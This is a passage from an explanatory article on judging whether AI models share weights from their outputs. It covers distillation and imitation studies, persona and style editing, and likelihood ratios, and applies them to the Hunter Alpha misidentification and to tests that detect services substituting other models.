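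| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

On these measures, the imitation model matched ChatGPT almost as closely as ChatGPT matched itself, though none of the imitation model's weights came from OpenAI. Most of the change happened within the first 20 million tokens, a tiny fraction of the text used in pre-training.

The imitation models learned ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge. Crowd workers rated about 70% of their answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT scored 31, imitation training lowered the 7-billion-weight LLaMA model's score from 17 to 10 and the 13-billion-weight model's from 20 to 15. When Gudibande and colleagues instead fine-tuned the models on about 6,000 factual questions with ChatGPT's answers, the scores rose to 22 and 27. A model can therefore learn a general style from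 far less data than it needs to gain general ability.

A gap in knowledge might therefore help expose an imitation that a reader would miss. But it would not prove that the weights are unrelated, because a heavily pruned copy of a model can also lose knowledge.

Later experiments extended this work to reasoning models, which reason at length in writing before they answer. According to *Marco-o1 v2* (2025), small distilled models often reproduce the reasoning patterns of large ones without learning the logic behind them. The small models repeat themselves, question their own steps too often and sometimes never reach an answer. But imitation can also pass on real ability. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) compares a distilled model with one that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. The distilled model often went back over earlier steps and wrote words such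 as "wait" and "maybe", which the other model almost never used.

Some of what a student learns from its teacher is harder for a reader to notice. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, tried to identify a student's teacher from a list of candidates. Overlap in short word sequences was unreliable, but recurring sequences of parts of speech, such as an article followed by an adjective and a noun, worked better because students tended to favour the same ones as their teachers. Distillation is therefore a possible explanation even when two models share subtle grammatical habits that nobody would think to copy.

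### Different styles from one set of weights

Sun and colleagues also collected answers to the UltraChat prompts from the post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and fine-tuned one copy of the Qwen2.5 7B base model on each set. A classifier told the two copies' answers apart 98.9% of the time, even though the copies had started from identical weights. In their other experiment, two different base models were hard to tell apart after training on the same dialogues. In both experiments, the models' style came mainly from the fine-tuning text.

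Post-training also makes a model's style differ from that of its base model, which was never trained to answer as an assistant. This helps explain the 96.8% accuracy, mentioned earlier, in telling apart the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5 7B.

Wu and colleagues tested the same two models with TokenPrint and found them very similar, with a score of 0.76. Qwen2.5 7B and the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.20, about the average for unrelated models. TokenPrint's prompts are unfinished sentences without chat formatting, and the likely next tokens after "The capital of Bhutan is" probably depend much more on pre-training than on how an assistant addresses its users. Two related models can therefore answer in very different styles while their other outputs still reveal the relationship.

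Developers can also give a model a distinct character with fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to train 11 personas, such as sarcastic, poetic and loving, into each of three chat models. They described each persona in about ten first-person statements. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, then answered prompts in character, and the researchers trained the smaller models to favor these answers over their own. Finally, each model wrote 12,000 texts in which it described itself or talked with a copy of itself, and was fine-tuned on them.

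The resulting versions of Llama 3.1 8B write in very different styles, even though they come from the same model. When asked where to buy steroids, they all decline to help, but the sarcastic version jokes that the user must be planning to become the next Arnold Schwarzenegger, and the poetic version talks about rivers carving stone.

The same training also made unrelated models more alike. To measure a model's character, Maiya and colleagues told it to adopt one of two randomly chosen traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without revealing its choice. GLM 4.5 Air judged which trait the model's answer showed, and the researchers used 25,000 of these judgments to rank about 150 traits for each model. The average correlation between the rankings of Llama, Qwen and Gemma rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after all three were trained on the loving persona.

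GLM 4.5 Air was both teacher and judge in this experiment, which may have inflated the second figure. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as judges can introduce bias. Still, the training gave one model 11 characters and gave three separately developed models nearly the same character, so a shared character is poor evidence of ancestry.

#### System prompts

System prompts vary in how well they change a model's style. A pilot for *PersonaFactory* (2026) used system prompts to set 12 answer styles, and models adopted the requested style in about two-thirds of 1,000 conversations. Xu and Sheng, whose method for editing weights is described below, report 99% when prompting for simpler styles such as "happy" or "concise".

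A style from a system prompt is also easier to remove than one from training. Maiya and colleagues added instructions to the user's message, such as to ignore any role-play and answer naturally. Models given their persona by a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant, while the fine-tuned models usually stayed in character. An observer who suspects that a system prompt is hiding a familiar model could add similar instructions. If the model's style doesn't change, it may come from fine-tuning, which doesn't rule out shared weights either.

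Text written in a persona still carries some traces of the underlying model. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), several models wrote text as a pirate or a scientist, and each model then processed its own text and the others'. The entropy of a model's output distribution, which is low when a few tokens have most of the probability, was lower when the model processed its own text than when it processed another model's text in the same persona. Measuring entropy requires token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

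*LLMpedia* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the frequencies of function words, such as "the" and "of", are a stable fingerprint of a model. In the study, models wrote encyclopedia articles under different political personas. The personas changed the content and in some cases the section headings, but function-word frequencies stayed nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.96 to 0.98 (1 means identical proportions). However, most English texts use function words in broadly similar proportions, so a high score identifies a model only if texts by other models score clearly lower.

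#### Small edits to the weights

It's also possible to change a model's tone by editing its weights directly. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, did this without any further training. They gave a model 10,000 instructions, once with a system prompt that requested a style and once without, and recorded its activations each time. The average difference between the two sets of activations is a list of numbers that represents the style as a direction in activation space. They scaled this direction to length one, which gives $\hat r$, and changed the matrices $W$ through which each layer passes on its results:

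$$W'=W+\alpha\,\hat r\,\hat r^{\top}W.$$

If the original matrix outputs $v$ for some input, the edited matrix outputs $v+\alpha(\hat r\cdot v)\hat r$. The edit multiplies the part of $v$ along the style direction by $1+\alpha$ and leaves the rest unchanged. Xu and Sheng found that values of $\alpha$ between 1.1 and 1.4 worked best. An $\alpha$ of 1.2, for example, multiplies that part by 2.2.

They tested the method on Llama 3 8B Instruct with eight styles, including happy, verbose, poetic and French. GPT-4 judged that 95% of the edited models' answers had the intended style, compared with none of the original model's. They write that editing produces the intended style more reliably than system prompts do, but their results table gives system prompts 99%. The edit lowered GPT-4's average rating of the answers from 7.89 to 7.13 out of 10. So a single direction is enough to change a model's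 tone or even its language without changing which model it descends from, though the answers get somewhat worse.

Fine-tuning sometimes uses directions that already exist in the network. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) examined Qwen2.5 models fine-tuned on insecure code. Such training can cause harmful behaviour in unrelated conversations. With LoRA, the weight changes lined up with an existing direction for this harmful persona 3.7 times as strongly as expected by chance. Full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, moved the weights the opposite way along that direction. A marked change in character may therefore need little change in the weights, but how the weights change depends on the training method.

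### The DeepSeek-R1 distillations

In 2025, DeepSeek released several small models made by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on answers generated by R1. These models have R1's style, but by the definition used here, they share ancestry with Qwen or Llama and not with R1.

R1's distillations get their way of answering from R1. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) measured how much reasoning different models write before they answer. R1 and its distillations put their reasoning in a separate passage, so the researchers could count the tokens in it. The models the distillations started from had no such passage, and the researchers had to add "Let's think step by step" to their prompts. Someone who judged only by this habit would group the distillations with R1.

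Wu and colleagues tested whether TokenPrint could find the weights behind five of these models. For each distillation, they ranked 33 candidates by raw score. The candidates included the distillation's documented base, other distillations and models from several other developers.

| Distillation | Highest-ranked candidate | Documented base | Rank of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen3-0.6B (0.27) | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (0.26) | 2 |
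| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (0.31) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (0.31) | 1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (0.47) | Qwen2.5-14B (0.46) | 2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (0.58) | Qwen2.5-32B (0.57) | 2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (0.32) | Llama-3.1-8B (0.29) | 2 |

The base was among the top two candidates in all five cases, though it came first in only one. A random ranking would put it in the top two only about 6% of the time. Even if an observer already knew that a distillation came from the Qwen family, 17 candidates would remain, and a random choice of two would include the right one only 12% of the time.

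TokenPrint was most useful for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. DeepSeek started from the mathematical version of Qwen2.5-7B, although the model's size and tokenizer suggest the general-purpose version. TokenPrint ranked the mathematical version first, with a score of 0.31 against 0.24 for the next candidate. In this case, the outputs contained information about the weights that the size and tokenizer did not.

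The top-ranked candidate was right in three of five cases if any model with shared ancestry counts, not just the parent. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct aren't the parents of the corresponding distillations, but they descend from the same bases. The other two candidates were wrong by this standard. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B learned from the same teacher as the 14B distillation but started from a different base, and Qwen3-0.6B belongs to a later generation of Qwen models.

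A ranking produces a top candidate even when the right answer is missing. When Wu and colleagues removed each distillation's base from the list, the top candidate was still a model related through the same developer in all five cases. After they also removed the other distillations and the Instruct versions of the same base, the top candidate was less than 1% ahead of the next in four of the five cases. A narrow lead may therefore indicate that no close relative is on the list, but the researchers say that setting a reliable cut-off would require separate data.

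A low score doesn't prove that two models have separate ancestry either. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Qwen made by continuing the pre-training of its general 7B model, so R1-Distill-Qwen-7B shares ancestry with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. But after the mathematical training and the distillation from R1, the Instruct model was not among its five closest matches. The fifth match scored only 0.23, so the similarity between the two related models was no higher than about the average for unrelated ones.

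Wu and colleagues also tested whether the distilled model resembled its teacher. They collected 24 first tokens for each prompt from the public service for DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek developed R1, and checked how often V3's most frequent first token was also the top choice of each of 13 other chat models. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with V3 on 69% of the prompts and R1-Distill-Llama-8B on 79%, so training on R1's answers seems to have moved the Llama model closer to the DeepSeek family, even though it took no weights from that family.

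This shift is visible only because the model's starting point is known. Qwen3-14B, which is not an R1 distillation, agreed with V3 on 86% of the prompts, more than any of the distillations did. As a group, the distillations did not stand out from other models by Chinese developers, so no one could have identified them from the agreement scores alone.

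## How much a stylistic match should count as evidence

People who suspect that two chatbots run on the same network usually reason like this:

1. The two models' answers match in style.
2. Models with shared weights usually match in style.
3. So these two models share weights.

A stylistic match between two models doesn't prove that they share weights, even if models that share weights usually match. People with malaria usually have a fever, but a fever alone is poor evidence of malaria because it has many other causes. The argument from style also needs the premise that models without shared weights rarely match.

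It is doubtful that two models with similar styles must share weights, because common training text and imitation can both make unrelated models write alike. Fine-tuning can also give models that started from the same weights very different styles, so a difference in style isn't reliable evidence that they are unrelated.

How strongly a stylistic match suggests that two models are related depends on how much more often related models match than unrelated ones do. Changing the standard for a match doesn't get around this, because it affects both groups. If a few shared phrases are enough, nearly all related models will match, but so will many unrelated ones. A stricter standard excludes more of the unrelated models, but also some of the related ones.

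### The likelihood ratio and prior odds

The likelihood ratio measures exactly this. It is the probability of a match if two models share weights, divided by the probability of a match if they don't:

$$\mathrm{LR}=\frac{P(\text{match}\mid\text{shared weights})}{P(\text{match}\mid\text{no shared weights})}.$$

The second premise concerns only the top of this fraction. Suppose that 90% of related pairs match. If 5% of unrelated pairs also match, the ratio is 18 and a match is good evidence. If 60% of unrelated pairs match, the ratio is 1.5 and a match is weak evidence, although related models match just as often. If the ratio is 1, a match is no evidence, and if it is below 1, a match is evidence against shared weights.

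The probability of shared weights after a match also depends on how probable they were beforehand. This prior probability comes from everything except the match, such as the developer's record or the timing of a release. The calculation is simplest with odds, so a prior of 10% becomes odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\text{posterior odds}=\mathrm{LR}\times\text{prior odds}.$$

With a prior of 10%, a likelihood ratio of 18 gives odds of 2 to 1, or 67%, while a ratio of 1.5 gives odds of 1 to 6, or 14%. Two observers with different priors will reach different conclusions from the same match, but they can still agree on the ratio, which measures how strong the stylistic evidence is.

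### One label, two likelihood ratios

Sun and colleagues' experiments provide measurements for a simple case. Suppose an anonymous chatbot is either ChatGPT or Grok, and a classifier attributes one of its answers to ChatGPT. We want to know whether the chatbot is ChatGPT itself, which is the clearest case of shared weights. Grok comes from a different company and has no documented shared weights with ChatGPT.

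Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish ChatGPT's answers from Grok's, and it was right 97.7% of the time. If its errors fall equally on the two models, it attributes 97.7% of ChatGPT's answers and 2.3% of Grok's to ChatGPT. An attribution to ChatGPT therefore has a likelihood ratio of 97.7/2.3, or about 42. If the prior probability that ChatGPT wrote an answer is 10%, this attribution raises it to about 83%.

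A match to ChatGPT is much weaker evidence when the classifier has never seen Grok's writing. In the left-out-model test described earlier, such a classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. It would probably attribute about 97% of ChatGPT's own answers correctly, since Sun and colleagues' main five-model classifier was right 97.1% of the time overall. The ratio is then 97/82.8, or about 1.2, which raises a prior of 10% to only about 12%. Even if the classifier identified all of ChatGPT's answers correctly, the ratio would be only 1.21.

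Grok's style was the same in both experiments, but the second classifier had no examples showing how that style differs from ChatGPT's. Anyone trying to identify a newly released chatbot has the same problem.

Grok was the most extreme case, but for other unfamiliar models the classifier also chose one label clearly more often than any other. The ratios in the last column of the table are upper bounds, because they assume that the classifier always recognises the listed model's own answers.

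| Left-out model | Most common label | Share of answers with that label | Highest possible likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | ChatGPT | 82.8% | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek | Phi-4 | 76.0% | 1.3 |
| ChatGPT | Phi-4 | 55.9% | 1.8 |

The classifier also attributed most of Claude's and Gemini's answers to ChatGPT when it hadn't been trained on those models, and it attributed most of Phi-4's to ChatGPT or DeepSeek. Within this group, resembling ChatGPT was close to the normal result for an unfamiliar model.

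### Why more answers are not enough

Collecting more answers could solve this problem if each answer is independent evidence, because the ratios then multiply. Two answers that the first classifier attributes to ChatGPT would carry a combined ratio of about 1,800. Even the weak ratio of about 1.2 would grow to nearly 5 after ten such labels in a row. With a few hundred answers, an observer could tell ChatGPT from Grok by whether the second classifier attributes 97% of them to ChatGPT or only 83%.

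This works only because Sun and colleagues measured Grok's rate. For a model that nobody has tested, the rate could be 20%, 83% or 97%. Suppose that the classifier attributes 830 of an anonymous model's 1,000 answers to ChatGPT. The observer now knows the model's rate, $\theta$, to within about two percentage points. To interpret it, the observer also needs to know how common that rate is among relatives of ChatGPT, $h(\theta)$, and among unrelated models, $g(\theta)$. As the number of answers grows, the likelihood ratio approaches

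$$\frac{h(\theta)}{g(\theta)}.$$

With another thousand answers from the same model, the observer could measure $\theta$ more precisely but would learn nothing more about $h$ or $g$. If one unrelated model in ten resembles ChatGPT as closely as a relative does, the ratio for a match can't exceed 10, however many answers the observer collects. The observer can learn how often unrelated models match only by testing more of them.

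### Reference sets and the 1/(n + 1) limit

Thakur and Khoury test whether a suspect model is related to a candidate, the model it may descend from, by using a reference set of models known to be unrelated to the candidate. They compute the candidate's similarity to the suspect and to each reference model, and call the suspect related only if it scores higher than every reference. Their test compares weights, but the procedure works for any similarity score, including a stylistic one.

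Suppose that the suspect is really just another unrelated model. With $n$ references, there are then $n+1$ unrelated models. If nothing else sets the suspect apart, each of them is equally likely to have the highest score, so the suspect comes first by luck with a probability of $1/(n+1)$. If $r$ references score at least as high as the suspect, the p-value, which is the probability of a rank this high by luck, is

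$$p=\frac{r+1}{n+1}.$$

With $n$ reference models, the lowest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$. A p-value of 5% therefore requires at least 19 references, and 1% requires at least 99. Sun and colleagues' left-out-model test used six models, so a suspected relative of ChatGPT would have only the other five as references. If it resembled ChatGPT more than all five did, the p-value would still be 17%, even though the researchers collected thousands of answers from each model.

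Counting pairs of models can make a reference set seem larger than it is. The 24 unrelated pairs in one of Thakur and Khoury's benchmarks come from only three separately trained root models and their descendants. Descendants of one root resemble each other, so they don't provide independent evidence about how unrelated models behave. Thakur and Khoury therefore treat the number of independent roots as the effective sample size. Likewise, the 418 pairs without a documented relationship in Wu and colleagues' TokenPrint test came from only 32 models, several of which belong to the same line.

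Shared weights can also remain uncertain when the p-value is small. If a suspect outscores all 19 references, the p-value is 5%. Assuming a true relative would always outscore them, the likelihood ratio is 20, which raises a 10% prior probability of shared weights to 69%, not 95%.

#### Choosing fair references

The calculation assumes that an unrelated suspect would be no more likely than the references to score highly. This assumption, called exchangeability, fails if the references had fewer opportunities to become similar to the candidate. For example, a reasoning model from 2026 may resemble another from that year more than any chatbot from 2024 does, simply because developers' methods have changed.

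A student trained from fresh weights on the candidate's answers could also outscore every ordinary reference model, despite sharing no weights with the candidate. A fair reference set for a test of ancestry should therefore include such students. In Thakur and Khoury's benchmark of small networks, 6 of the 22 unrelated pairs involve them.

A match is weaker evidence when an observer finds it by searching through several models. Someone who compares an anonymous model with ten known models and reports only the closest has ten chances of a coincidental match. Even if each comparison has a 1% chance of a false match, the chance of at least one can be nearly 10%.

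### The "Artificial Hivemind" dispute

Ordinary similarity between models can look unusual if it is compared with a poorly chosen reference. This is the main issue in a dispute over a well-known claim that language models all give much the same answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations, and reported on 25 in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times.

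The researchers used an OpenAI embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. For two answers with lists $u$ and $v$, the similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

It is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have little in common.

Average similarity between two different models' answers to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, scored 0.81. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and synthetic text as possible causes but don't establish the cause.

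An observer could easily take a score of 0.81 as a sign of shared weights, especially when compared with the 0.1 to 0.2 that the paper reports for randomly paired answers from its whole collection.

#### A fairer comparison

This reference is flawed because randomly paired answers usually respond to different requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, give the example of a blurb for an invented religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air contained twice as much oxygen. These texts share no topic, vocabulary or format. Any two writers who kept to the same topic would score higher, whether or not they thought alike. In the current version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues also describe the figure as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline.

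Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. For instance, one answer might liken time to a river and the other to a thief. They used Jiang and colleagues' data from 43 models and sorted the answers by idea in two ways. A clustering algorithm grouped answers to 50 requests by their embeddings, and Claude Fable 5 labelled the main idea of each answer to 15 requests.

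They then counted how many of these pairs exceeded 0.8, a threshold Jiang and colleagues had used to describe convergence. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61.2% of pairs exceeded it. The last column compares that figure with each reference.

| Reference pairs | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 | 61.2% as a multiple of that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | 0.05% | About 1,200 |
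| Same request, different ideas (clustering algorithm) | 0.72 | 32% | 1.9 |
| Same request, different ideas (Claude Fable 5) | 0.70 | 20% | 3.1 |

Changing the reference thus reduces an apparently enormous effect to a modest one, though Jiang and colleagues' pairs still exceed the threshold two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues say the published evidence doesn't establish an artificial hivemind, and that much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same request. They do not conclude that models are diverse.

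The remaining effect also has less to do with similarity between models than it may seem. The 61.2% figure comes from a test of how much each model repeats itself, so both answers in a pair are by the same model. For different models, the average scores of 0.71 to 0.82 should be compared with the medians of 0.70 and 0.72 for different ideas. The 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o is then about 0.1 above what the request alone could produce, though this comparison is rough because the two groups of figures cover different sets of requests.

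Schaeffer and colleagues built the fairer reference from models' answers, so any habits that all the models share raise the reference scores and hide part of the effect. Human answers would be a better reference. The researchers collected some from crowd workers for three prompts, but didn't use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

Embedding similarity is also a poor measure of style. Two answers to different requests had a similarity of 0.111 when the same model wrote both and 0.109 when different models did. A model's style therefore had almost no effect on the score when the topics differed. The data can't show whether style matters more within a single topic.

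#### Common and rare matches

Jiang and colleagues also measured how thoroughly the models' answers mix. From the 1,250 answers that 25 models gave to each request, they took the 50 most similar and counted how many models had written them. The average was about 8. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this number has no baseline either. The average would be 1 if the models' answers never overlapped, and about 22 if it made no difference which model wrote an answer. Nobody has measured the average for 25 truly different writers, so it is unclear whether 8 is high.

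In the paper's best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked models for a metaphor about time and reported two visible clusters of answers, one about a river and one about a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers and a weaver in only 13.6%. They describe the pattern as one dominant metaphor followed by many rare ones.

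A match is stronger evidence when the shared trait is rarer. If an anonymous model and a candidate both compare time to a river, the likelihood ratio is at most 1/0.805, or about 1.2, because most unrelated models do the same. The calligrapher metaphor appeared in 2.7% of the answers, so a match on it could have a ratio as high as 37.

But even this calculation counts answers, not models. The 2.7% represents 20 answers, which may come from very few models, since the rarer metaphors came largely from five models that often listed several in one answer. If one of the 15 models regularly compares time to a calligrapher and the other 14 never do, we should expect about one unrelated model in 15 to have the habit. The ratio for sharing it would then be at most about 15, and this estimate would be very uncertain because it is based on a single model.

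The wording of the request also affects how informative a match is. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 12 topics, and time was among the least varied. Across all 12, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the answers that Claude Fable 5 could classify. This fell to about 35% with the prompts that most strongly discouraged obvious answers. An observer comparing two models can use such prompts to make coincidental matches less common, although the gain here was moderate.

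### Hunter Alpha

Hunter Alpha, the anonymous model mentioned earlier, appeared on 11 March 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies. Many people guessed that it was an early version of DeepSeek V4, which Chinese media expected as soon as April. Reuters' *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing* (2026) described the clues behind this guess:

- The chatbot called itself a Chinese model trained mainly in Chinese.
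- It gave May 2025 as the end of its training data, as DeepSeek's own chatbot did.
- Its page listed about a trillion parameters and a context window of a million tokens, which matched rumours about V4.
- Its written reasoning resembled DeepSeek's.

Daniel Dewhurst, an AI engineer who had analysed the model, considered the reasoning "probably the strongest signal". He told Reuters that reasoning style "is hard to disguise and tends to reflect how a model was trained".

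The guess was wrong. On 18 March, Xiaomi identified Hunter Alpha as an early internal test build of its own model, MiMo-V2-Pro. DeepSeek's V4 entered preview more than a month later, as TechCentral reported on 24 April.

#### What the clues were worth

Each clue fitted DeepSeek, but its likelihood ratio also depends on how well it fitted other developers. Training mainly in Chinese makes an American developer less likely, but it doesn't favour DeepSeek over Xiaomi. The May 2025 data cutoff matched DeepSeek's existing chatbot, but a next-generation model might well have had newer data, so the match wasn't especially probable even if Hunter Alpha was V4. The size and context window matched only rumours about V4, and Xiaomi was building a model with the same specifications.

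Several clues that point the same way can also look stronger than they are. Suppose DeepSeek had a prior probability of 20%, and the date, the size and the context window were each three times as probable for V4 as for another company's model. If the clues were independent, the combined ratio would be 27 and the probability would rise to 87%. But companies that build large reasoning models at the same time often make similar choices about all three. If the clues mostly reflect this one fact, the ratio is closer to 3 and the probability is about 43%. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody measured the actual ratios.

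Dewhurst's remark about reasoning style may well be true, but the conclusion people drew from it doesn't follow. If style reflects how developers trained a model, two companies with similar training methods or data can produce similar styles from different weights. The Standard reported that Luo Fuli, a former DeepSeek researcher who had worked on R1, ran Xiaomi's model team. Her experience could explain some of the resemblance, although nobody has shown that it does.

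Umur Ozkul, who runs independent tests of AI models, told Reuters before the announcement that Hunter Alpha was probably not DeepSeek's V4. He had found that it handled tokens differently from DeepSeek's existing models and showed signs of a different architecture. These differences weren't proof, because DeepSeek could have changed both for a new generation. But he had checked features that should have matched if Hunter Alpha came from DeepSeek, whereas most of the other clues would have fitted several companies.

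A proper reference set for Hunter Alpha would have included recent reasoning models from other Chinese developers, since one of them might have made it. Another anonymous model, Pony Alpha, had appeared on OpenRouter in February, and Zhipu confirmed five days later that the model was part of its GLM-5 system. If the reasoning of several such models resembled DeepSeek's as closely as Hunter Alpha's did, the resemblance would have been very weak evidence of Hunter Alpha's origin. None of the developers Reuters quoted described such a comparison.

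Knowing who built a model also doesn't establish where its weights came from. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so another company could start from them and train further. Nothing reported about Hunter Alpha suggests that Xiaomi did this, but the company's announcement disproved only the claim that the model was DeepSeek V4. It didn't rule out shared ancestry with DeepSeek's models. Xiaomi has since released a successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, as an open model with 1.02 trillion parameters, so researchers can examine the successor's weights directly.

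### When a match is weak or strong evidence

A stylistic match is strongest as evidence when the list of possible sources is short and complete. For example, suppose a company has licensed two known models and an observer wants to know which one answers customers' questions. A classifier trained on both, with the same system prompt and settings, can give a ratio like the 42 for ChatGPT and Grok. More answers then help, because the observer knows how both models behave.

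If the source could be a model that nobody has tested, the observer needs other evidence that a match is rare. Polite openings, bullet points and popular metaphors are poor features to use, because many chatbots share them. An odd habit with no obvious benefit is better, provided that the observer has looked for it in many independently developed models of the same kind and period. Even if 20 such models all lack the habit, as many as 14% of unrelated models could still have it, since 20 models in a row would then lack it about 5% of the time. At that share, the likelihood ratio would be only about 7, even if every relative had the habit. The observer should also choose the habit before looking at the suspect, because any two models will share some unusual features by chance.

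The likelihood ratio also depends on which alternative the observer is considering. A match may be strong evidence against the theory that two companies worked separately with different data, but almost no evidence against the theory that one company trained its model on the other's answers. In Gudibande and colleagues' experiment, for example, the imitation model matched ChatGPT's use of lists 81% of the time, and a second ChatGPT answer matched it 83% of the time. For someone deciding between ChatGPT and its imitator, a match in list use therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.02.

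## Output tests that are more specific than style

A test can be more specific than one based on list use if it relies on a feature that a model with different weights would be unlikely to have, even if that model learned from the same text or from the other model's answers. The aim is to lower the probability of a match between unrelated models, which is one term of the likelihood ratio.

The best candidates for a more specific test are features that no developer chose on purpose. When a chatbot is asked for a random number, 47 is no better an answer than 53, so two separately trained models may well favour different numbers. The shuffled order of the training text is even more arbitrary, because another developer training on the same text will almost certainly shuffle it differently.

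Which test to use depends on the question. A customer may want to know whether a service runs exactly the model it advertises, while a developer may want to know whether a rival built a product from the developer's weights. A fine-tuned copy should count as a match in the developer's test but not in the customer's.

### Is this exactly the model advertised?

A company that sells access to an open model can save money by running a smaller model, or a heavily quantized copy, under the same name. Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed model equality testing in 2025 to detect such substitutions. According to *One Sequence Is Enough* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the tester sends the service and a trusted reference model the same requests to continue a text, write code or respond to an instruction. The tester then checks whether both sets of answers could have come from the same distribution.

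The test uses a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares similarity within each set of answers with similarity across the two sets. Let $x$ and $x'$ be answers from the service, $y$ and $y'$ answers from the reference, and $k$ a function that scores how similar two answers are. Then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)].$$

Suppose $k$ is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, and take the earlier three-token example for KL divergence. Two draws from $P$ are identical 66% of the time, two draws from $Q$ 36% of the time, and one draw from each 38% of the time. The squared discrepancy is $0.66+0.36-0.76=0.26$, whereas equal distributions would give zero. Real samples rarely give exactly zero even when the distributions are equal, so a tester can pool the answers, split them at random into two groups many times, and count how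 often a random split gives a value at least as large as the real one.

*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) reports that Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services for Llama models and found that 11 deviated from the developer's reference weights. Quantization, a hidden system prompt or different sampling settings can change the output distribution, so a deviation doesn't necessarily mean that a service ran an unrelated model. If the test finds no difference, a larger sample might still reveal one.

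#### One-word answers

Bruckner's own check uses requests that need only a one-word answer, such as "Name a random number between 1 and 100". Language models' answers to these are far from random. In 30 tries, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. Claude Sonnet 5 most often answered 47 and Llama 3.3 most often answered 53, while GPT-4o gave a mix of 42, 37 and 57.

Bruckner put ten such tasks, including a colour, a city and a coin flip, to 165 models in four languages. This gave 40 answer distributions per model, and the whole collection cost $34.44. To compare two distributions, Bruckner used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each one is from their average $M$:

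$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q).$$

Unlike KL divergence, this distance doesn't depend on the order of the two distributions and never exceeds 1. In the three-token example it is 0.13. When averaged over the 40 distributions, the distance had a median of 0.14 between two halves of the same model's answers, 0.23 between the same model's answers from two providers, and 0.46 between the answers of two models.

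The tester accepts a service's claim if the service's distance from the reference is below a threshold. With the threshold set to make the two error rates equal, the tester rejected 7.3% of true claims and accepted 7.3% of false ones. True claims were therefore about 13 times as likely to be accepted as false ones (a likelihood ratio of 92.7/7.3). Using only eight of the 40 distributions, which takes about 120 one-word answers, raised the error rate to 10.6%.

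These rates probably overstate how well the method works. For the true claims, Bruckner compared two halves of one set of answers. When the reference came from a different provider, AUROC fell from 0.971 to 0.880. The false claims paired each model with every other model in the collection. Most of those were not close relatives, and a quantized copy or a sibling would be harder to detect.

Bruckner also found that 10 of 34 pairs of providers gave surprisingly different answers under the same model name. According to the paper, these pairs differ more than two distinct models typically do, but to be counted, a pair only had to be farther apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models.

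The distances are weaker evidence of ancestry. When Bruckner assigned each model to the family of its nearest neighbour, 59.5% of the assignments were correct, compared with 18.4% by chance. One of Nvidia's Nemotron models descends from Llama 3.3 but was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro, the successor to the model behind Hunter Alpha, was also close to the Qwen models and not to DeepSeek. This is weak evidence about its weights, since only half of the models that the method placed in the Qwen family belonged there.

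The most striking match was between an open Qwen model and Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own. Their distance was 0.141, about the same as between two halves of one model's answers. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding and not an accusation. The match came from a search through some 13,500 pairs of models, so coincidence is more likely than in a test of one suspected pair. If it isn't a coincidence, the two models could be the same file, or one could be a fine-tuned copy or a very faithful imitation of the other.

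#### Integer sequences

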